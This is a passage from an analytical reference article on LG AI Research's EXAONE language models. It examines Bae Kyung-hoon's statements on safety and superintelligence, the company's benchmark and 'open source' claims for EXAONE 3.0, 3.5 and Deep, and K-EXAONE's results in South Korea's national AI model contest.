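Red-teaming means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. It became more important to LG in August 2024, when the institute let researchers download an EXAONE model for the first time. Two months earlier, in the letter to Senator Warner, the institute had said it needed no tools for public figures to report impersonation, partly because it had a limited group of customers. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for abuse and cut off a user, but it loses that control once people have their own copies.

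In the Korean press release for EXAONE 3.0, LG said in one sentence that it had red-teamed the model, deliberately attacking it to find and fix weak points. LG AI Research's *EXAONE 3.0* (2024) adds that the institute tested the model's ethics and security with its own datasets and outside ones. The institute published the model's scores from one outside test, a Korean benchmark for the trustworthiness of language models. It judged the model "excellent" at giving lawful answers and avoiding sexual discrimination, acknowledged that other areas needed improvement, and said it was disclosing the results as they were.

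Publishing weak results along with good ones was a step beyond the 2022 concert. Still, the scores only measure how a model handles a fixed list of questions. Attackers rephrase a request until something works, and the benchmark gives little indication of how long that would take. It also doesn't cover what happens if someone retrains a downloaded copy to remove its safeguards. The institute repeated the exercise for EXAONE 3.5 and published those results too, according to LG AI Research's *Inclusive AI*.

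### Superintelligence and loss of control

For Bae, safe AI meant AI that gives reliable answers, stays within the law and does not leave too many people worse off. Some AI researchers also worry that humans could lose control of an AI system, or that one could help somebody build a weapon capable of mass killing. Neither danger appears in Bae's November slides, his 2024 essay, the two newspaper reports of his 2023 remarks cited above or his quotations in the LG releases discussed here, though he may have spoken about them elsewhere. His call to prevent misuse could include weapons, but the slide gives no examples. LG's principles come closest to the problem of control in the line about AI operating as humans intend.

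In his May 2023 speech, Bae described three stages of AI: narrow AI for single tasks, general AI with reasoning comparable to a human's, and superintelligence, which surpasses human abilities. He said superintelligence could bring changes beyond imagination, such as reversing ageing and even making people immortal, and that companies should concentrate on generative AI to advance towards it. He also warned about hallucinations in specialist fields and urged his audience to overcome "indiscriminate fear of AI". The report of the speech includes nothing on how people would control a superintelligence.

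In the December 2024 release for EXAONE 3.5, LG quoted Bae as saying that the institute would speed up its work toward a superintelligence that industry could use, and would develop EXAONE into a frontier model representing Korea. If he meant the word as he had defined it in 2023, this was a far larger ambition than an AI as good as the top 1% of specialists. But LG set no date and no test for reaching it. Its plan for 2025 was more modest, AI agents that carry out tasks as well as answer questions, so "superintelligence" here may have been little more than a stronger name for expert AI. The safeguards in the release were also typical of office software: web searches and step-by-step reasoning to reduce hallucination, and encryption to keep staff data inside the company. LG did not mention any limits on what the agents may do, though agents that can act on their own need them.

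As a minister, Bae had to address the dangers of advanced AI more directly. iNews24 reported that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed slowing the development of the most advanced models so that safety measures could catch up. Bae replied that South Korea should not slow down because, unlike the leading countries, it was still catching up. *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지”* (Park, 2026) reports that he called instead for "speed responsibility", which meant accelerating research and industrial use while keeping effective safeguards. In November, amid concern about AI systems acting on their own, he promised a comprehensive response to the threats from AI, Financial News reported.

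## Claims against global rivals: the launches of 2024 and 2025

In 2021 LG compared EXAONE with GPT-3 mainly by size and language. From August 2024 it published EXAONE's test scores beside those of named foreign models, which let outsiders check its comparisons. In July 2024 Bae had talked about rival models at a forum for chief executives on the island of Jeju.

### The Jeju talk, July 2024

On 11 July 2024 Bae told the forum that a new EXAONE would come out in August, and it did. Most of his talk was advice to other companies, according to Asia Business Daily's *New Version of ExaOne to be Released in August* (2024). He said that buying expensive AI from Google or Microsoft was not always the best choice, and that a company should first work out which problem it wanted to solve, how hard the problem was and how much to spend on it.

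Bae illustrated the cost of the biggest models by describing GPT-4 as 20 connected models of 200 billion parameters each, and Anthropic's Claude 3 as a very large model with 100 billion. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size, which it deliberately left out of its technical report, and Anthropic had published no sizes for the three models in the Claude 3 family. The Claude 3 figure also doesn't support Bae's argument well, since it is only a third of the size LG had advertised for EXAONE in 2021. The article is a translation that misspells Bae's name in three different ways, so it may have the number wrong too. His advice still holds without either figure, because larger models generally cost more to run and many jobs do not need one.

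The article also gives two figures for what seems to be the same speed-up. In one, EXAONE reduced three years of work to one month, a 36-fold improvement. In the other, business and AI specialists could finish in three months what once took them three years, a 12-fold improvement. The article does not name a project that would show which figure is correct.

Bae admitted that LG had too few AI scientists for all the projects its companies requested, from cancer vaccines to battery materials. His solution was to combine the specialist versions of EXAONE with a general-purpose language model.

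### EXAONE 3.0 and its 13 first places

On 7 August 2024, LG released a general-purpose EXAONE 3.0 model with 7.8 billion parameters. LG wrote that the model ranked first on 13 benchmarks against open models of the same size, including Meta's Llama 3.1 and Google's Gemma 2.

The count is correct. *EXAONE 3.0 7.8B Instruction Tuned Language Model* (An, Bae and colleagues, 2024) compares the model with five rivals on 25 tests, which LG's researchers ran themselves. The rivals were the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, and small models from Alibaba (Qwen 2), Microsoft (Phi 3) and the French company Mistral. Eight of EXAONE's 13 first places were on Korean tests. It came between third and fifth out of six on reasoning and on most of the general tests in English.

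EXAONE 3.0's best English results were in conversation. In his August essay for LG AI Research, Bae wrote that it beat open models of similar size on four conversation tests: MT-Bench, Arena-Hard, WildBench and AlpacaEval. Maginative's news report on the launch, *LG Releases EXAONE 3.0*, lists top scores on only the first three, so Bae's claim about AlpacaEval may be wrong.

LG also wrote that the model's Korean was the best in the world, but the five rivals in the comparison were all small models from non-Korean developers. The comparison supports the useful but much narrower claim that EXAONE handled Korean better than small foreign models did.

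A same-size comparison helps a buyer choose the best model that will run on a particular computer, but it does not show how that model ranks against the strongest systems. The tables omit GPT-4 and Claude 3, the models Bae had talked about in Jeju, as well as the largest Llama 3.1, which had 405 billion parameters and had come out two weeks before EXAONE 3.0. LG stated the size limit in the body of its release but omitted it from the heading, which placed EXAONE among the top performers of all open-source models.

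### EXAONE 3.5

LG released EXAONE 3.5 four months later, on 9 December, in sizes of 2.4, 7.8 and 32 billion parameters. It could take in about 100 pages of text at once. Bae said in an LG announcement that generative AI was advancing so quickly that fast upgrades mattered. In the same announcement, he promised a frontier model for Korea, meaning one of the most capable models in the world.

LG's English-language announcement (2024) claimed "top performance among global open source AI models in 20 benchmarks" and mentioned real-world use, long texts, coding and maths. The technical report, *EXAONE 3.5* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2024), supports only part of this. It sorts the 20 tests into three groups and again compares each model with open ones of similar size. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was the closest rival overall. The last column below shows how often each model beat every other model in its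 size class, as counted for this reference.

| Model | Real-world use (7 tests) | Long texts (4 tests) | General ability (9 tests) | First places out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE 3.5 32B | 74.3 | 71.1 | 74.8 | 9 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 69.8 | 66.9 | 78.7 | 10 |
| EXAONE 3.5 7.8B | 70.7 | 66.6 | 70.2 | 13 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 52.7 | 56.1 | 71.0 | 5 |
| EXAONE 3.5 2.4B | 61.1 | 63.4 | 63.3 | 16 |
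| Qwen 2.5 3B | 44.5 | 40.7 | 62.1 | 3 |

LG's largest model scored lower than Qwen on all nine general tests, including the two coding and two maths tests. The two smaller models came first on the coding tests in their classes, but no EXAONE 3.5 model came first in maths. Choi and colleagues described the general results more cautiously than the press release did, calling them "competitive".

The way the tests are marked may partly explain why the 32-billion-parameter model did so well on real-world use and worse on general ability. In five of the seven real-world tests, another AI model judges the answers, and EXAONE won all five, often by a wide margin. On AlpacaEval, its answers beat those of a GPT-4 model 60.6% of the time, against 41.0% for Qwen. The other two tests have answers or instructions that a program can check. EXAONE narrowly won the one on following instructions but lost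 the broader one, LiveBench, by 43.0 to 50.6. It seems to have been better at writing answers that the AI judges rated highly than at getting hard questions right.

The institute had built two of the four long-text tests itself, both in Korean. On one of them, the larger EXAONE model scored 85.3 and Qwen 73.5, a gap that accounts for about 70% of the model's total lead over Qwen on long texts.

The report is more favourable to LG on efficiency. Choi and colleagues estimated that Qwen 2.5 32B had taken 2.77 times as much computation to train as their own model. Their smallest model also beat the 7-billion-parameter Qwen on real-world use, with about a third of its parameters. These results are good evidence for Bae's point in Jeju about not paying for a larger model than a job needs. The report again made no comparison with a frontier model, so it isn't evidence that LG had built one.

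### "Open source" for research only

LG called both releases open source. Under the usual definition, maintained by the Open Source Initiative, an open-source licence must allow use for any purpose, including business. The EXAONE 3.5 licence allowed only research. It banned products that would earn money "directly or indirectly", as well as using the model's output to improve other models. LG also kept ownership of that output.

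Critics therefore preferred the narrower term "open weights", which means only that people can download the model's parameters. Maginative used it for EXAONE 3.0 and complained that the licence "severely constrains its use". The Decoder's *EXAONE Deep* contrasted that model's similar licence with those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which allowed commercial use. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, a survey of reasoning models, pointed out that LG had also not released EXAONE Deep's training data, so nobody outside the company could repeat the training.

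LG's reasons were the health of open research and the country's competitiveness in AI. Bae said that universities, research institutes and startups would be able to use the latest technology. LG also argued that anyone could check the models, which was true because a research licence is enough to rerun the benchmarks. The licence was much less useful to startups, which could experiment with EXAONE but needed a separate agreement with LG before selling anything built on it. LG invited companies to ask for such agreements, so the restriction also protected the commercial licences it hoped to sell.

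LG later changed its position and released K-EXAONE 2.0 in July 2026 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence (Kwon and Seo, 2026, *LG AI연구원, 국내 최대 750B 'K-엑사원 2.0' 공개*). Companies could now change the model and sell products based on it without asking LG.

### EXAONE Deep at Nvidia's conference

On 18 March 2025 Bae demonstrated EXAONE Deep at GTC, Nvidia's annual developer conference in San Jose, California. Deep is a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering. According to Asia Business Daily's *Making Exaone a Korean Representative Sovereign AI* (2025), Bae typed a question and pressed a button, and the screen displayed "Thinking" before the answer appeared. The translated article calls Deep an "inference" model because the Korean word covers both reasoning and inference.

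Visitors could also choose to search the whole web, academic papers or YouTube, so they were watching a search tool and a reasoning model work together. A few good answers at a conference stand were not enough to establish how often Deep was right.

Bae's own claim was modest: he said LG had wanted to verify internally that EXAONE could compete with ChatGPT "to some extent". Other companies were starting to combine reasoning models with ordinary language models, and he thought LG needed to be able to build a world-class reasoning model before it could prove itself with a combined one. He expected LG's combined model, EXAONE 4.0, around May.

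LG's published results broadly fit the phrase "to some extent". In *EXAONE Deep*, Bae, Choi and colleagues (2025) reported that the 2.4- and 7.8-billion-parameter versions beat models of comparable size and that the 32-billion-parameter version was competitive with leading open-weight models. On its download page, *EXAONE Deep 7.8B*, LG AI Research added that the 7.8-billion-parameter version outperformed o1-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. That was a real win over a product from the maker of ChatGPT, though The Decoder already considered o1-mini outdated. By LG's account, the largest version kept up with DeepSeek's much bigger R1 on some tests and lost to it on others.

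According to the survey, LG first trained Deep on 1.6 million examples to teach it to reason, then used 20,000 to steer it towards better answers and another 10,000 for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. The survey criticised LG for giving no detail on how performance could improve after the second stage, which makes it hard for other researchers to learn from the work.

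EXAONE 4.0 came out in July rather than May, and Bae had left by the time the institute presented it at that month's concert. His successor, Lee Hong-lak, said the model had taken first place in "almost all categories", including maths, science and the use of software tools, according to Financial News' *LG 'Exaone Ecosystem' Outshines Meta for the First Time* (2025). The article does not list the models EXAONE 4.0 beat. It names only one rival, Llama 4 Scout, the smaller of the two Llama 4 models that Meta had released that spring. A version of EXAONE 4.0 that also handles images surpassed Scout.

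### K-EXAONE in the national contest

Bae's wish for a frontier model to represent Korea resembled the aim of a contest that the science ministry launched in June 2025, shortly before he took over the ministry. The contest funds Korean teams to build general-purpose models that aim to reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading ones. LG's entry is K-EXAONE.

The ministry began with five teams. In January 2026 it eliminated the teams led by Naver Cloud and NC AI, and the startup Motif Technologies later took a vacant place. K-EXAONE had the highest benchmark score in the first round, 33.6 points out of 40.

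For the second round, the ministry asked Artificial Analysis, an independent company that tests AI models, to score the four entrants. Its index combines nine tests covering office work, coding, science, long documents and factual accuracy. iNews24 reported the scores on 13 August. The sizes and licence terms come from *750B 초거대부터 최대 처리 토큰 수 100만개까지…'독파모 4강' 스펙 비교* (Seo, 2026). All four models use only some of their parameters for each piece of text, which lowers their running costs.

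| Model | Developer | Total parameters | Parameters in use at once | Index score | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif 3 (size of the beta version) | Motif Technologies | 314 billion | 13 billion | 47 | Only with permission |
| Solar Open2 | Upstage | 250 billion | 15 billion | 37 | Allowed, with naming rules |
| A.X K2 | SK Telecom | 688 billion | 33 billion | 35 | Allowed |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | LG AI Research | 750 billion | 37 billion | 31 | Allowed |

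LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 was the largest of the four models but scored the lowest. The ministry said that all four had scored above 31, which slightly overstated LG's result. Motif 3 ranked tenth in the world, so the leading model must have scored at least 47, and K-EXAONE 2.0 reached at most two-thirds of that model's score. The government has not said that it uses this index to measure its 95% target, but on this evidence LG was far from the target.

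Yet on 18 August the ministry eliminated Motif and kept LG. The index counted for only 25 of the contest's 100 points. A Korean government agency's benchmarks counted for 15, expert evaluation for 35 and user evaluation for 25. If the ministry converted index scores in proportion, Motif's 16-point lead over LG was worth four contest points. The best and worst teams in the user evaluation were five points apart, so user scores alone could have cancelled that lead. The vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, said that Motif had outstanding technology but did less well on usability and practical application (Lee Gyu-lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). The ministry praised LG's model for reliability and risk management.

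The ministry did not publish the teams' rankings, so outsiders cannot check how LG advanced. This would be a weakness in any contest, but it matters more here because Bae, the minister, used to run one of the competing laboratories. There is no evidence that he influenced the result.

K-EXAONE 2.0 did better in the institute's own tests. Its average over 24 benchmarks was 70.1, up from 63.3 for the first-round model, and on one test of long documents it scored 94.4 against 71.5 for GLM-5.1, a leading Chinese model. Lim Woo-hyung conceded that the improvement might look modest. According to Park Ji-eun (2026), in *'K-엑사원' 독파모 3차수 진출…LG "글로벌 프런티어 AI 도전"*, he said that LG could not close the gap with the global companies using small models alone and had to learn to train very large ones. That is a reasonable argument for building a 750-billion-parameter model, but Motif did much better with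 fewer than half as many parameters.

The result led to an argument about how to judge such models. Seo (2026) reports in *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언* that some experts wanted the contest to depend less on any one benchmark, since developers can train for a particular test. Choi Byung-ho of Korea University argued that global tests miss what a national model needs, such as a fit with Korean factories, culture and security. Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University suggested limiting the weight of an outside index to 20 or 30%, which the ministry had in effect already done. Lee also proposed a larger change, which was for the ministry to measure usability with reproducible figures, such as response time and running cost, instead of impressions.

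Artificial Analysis revised its index in September. Its co-founder George Cameron told Jang that the revision had nothing to do with Motif's elimination (Jang, 2026, *한국 온 조지 카메론 AA 창업자 "AAII 개편, 모티프 독파모 탈락과 무관"*). The new scores may not be directly comparable with those from August.

### K-EXAONE 2.5 and the final round

On 9 November 2026 LG presented K-EXAONE 2.5, which is the second-round model with eight more weeks of work, and offered free access to it through an API. Hwang (2026), in *LG AI연구원, 'K-엑사원 2.5' 무료 개방⋯8주 만에 성능 70% 향상*, reported these scores, which LG measured itself:

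| Test | K-EXAONE 2.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GLM 5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automating office tasks | 74.6 | 74.9 | 71.6 |
| Finding information on the web | 78.0 | 75.8 | 79.0 |
| Software development | 59.2 | 58.4 | not reported |

If outsiders reproduce these results, LG has caught up with these two Chinese models on tasks an AI does by itself. Judging by its name, Flash is a lighter version of DeepSeek's model, so the table does not show how K-EXAONE compares with DeepSeek's best.

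LG also said that its combined score on 24 measures had risen by more than 70%. In July it had given an average of 70.1 on 24 benchmarks. A 70% rise from there would be about 119, and an average of percentage scores cannot pass 100, so LG must have used other tests or another way of combining them. Hwang's report includes no new score from Artificial Analysis.

Lim wants to finish a frontier-level EXAONE by January 2027. The ministry planned to choose the last two teams early in 2027, according to *업스테이지·LG·SKT, '독파모' 최종 단계 진출…내년 초 2개팀 선정* (Park Jong-jin, 2026). But by late September 2026 it was reportedly reviewing the whole contest and considering a separate company to build a frontier model.

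Bae had already said in August that the contest's evaluation system was "lagging behind global standards". On 29 September he wrote on Facebook that the third round would go ahead as planned and that Korea should pursue frontier AI at the same time (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). He added that industry did not need a massive frontier model for everything and should weigh cost, speed, security and specialisation in each field. This was close to his advice to chief executives in Jeju, except that he now also wanted Korea to build the biggest models.
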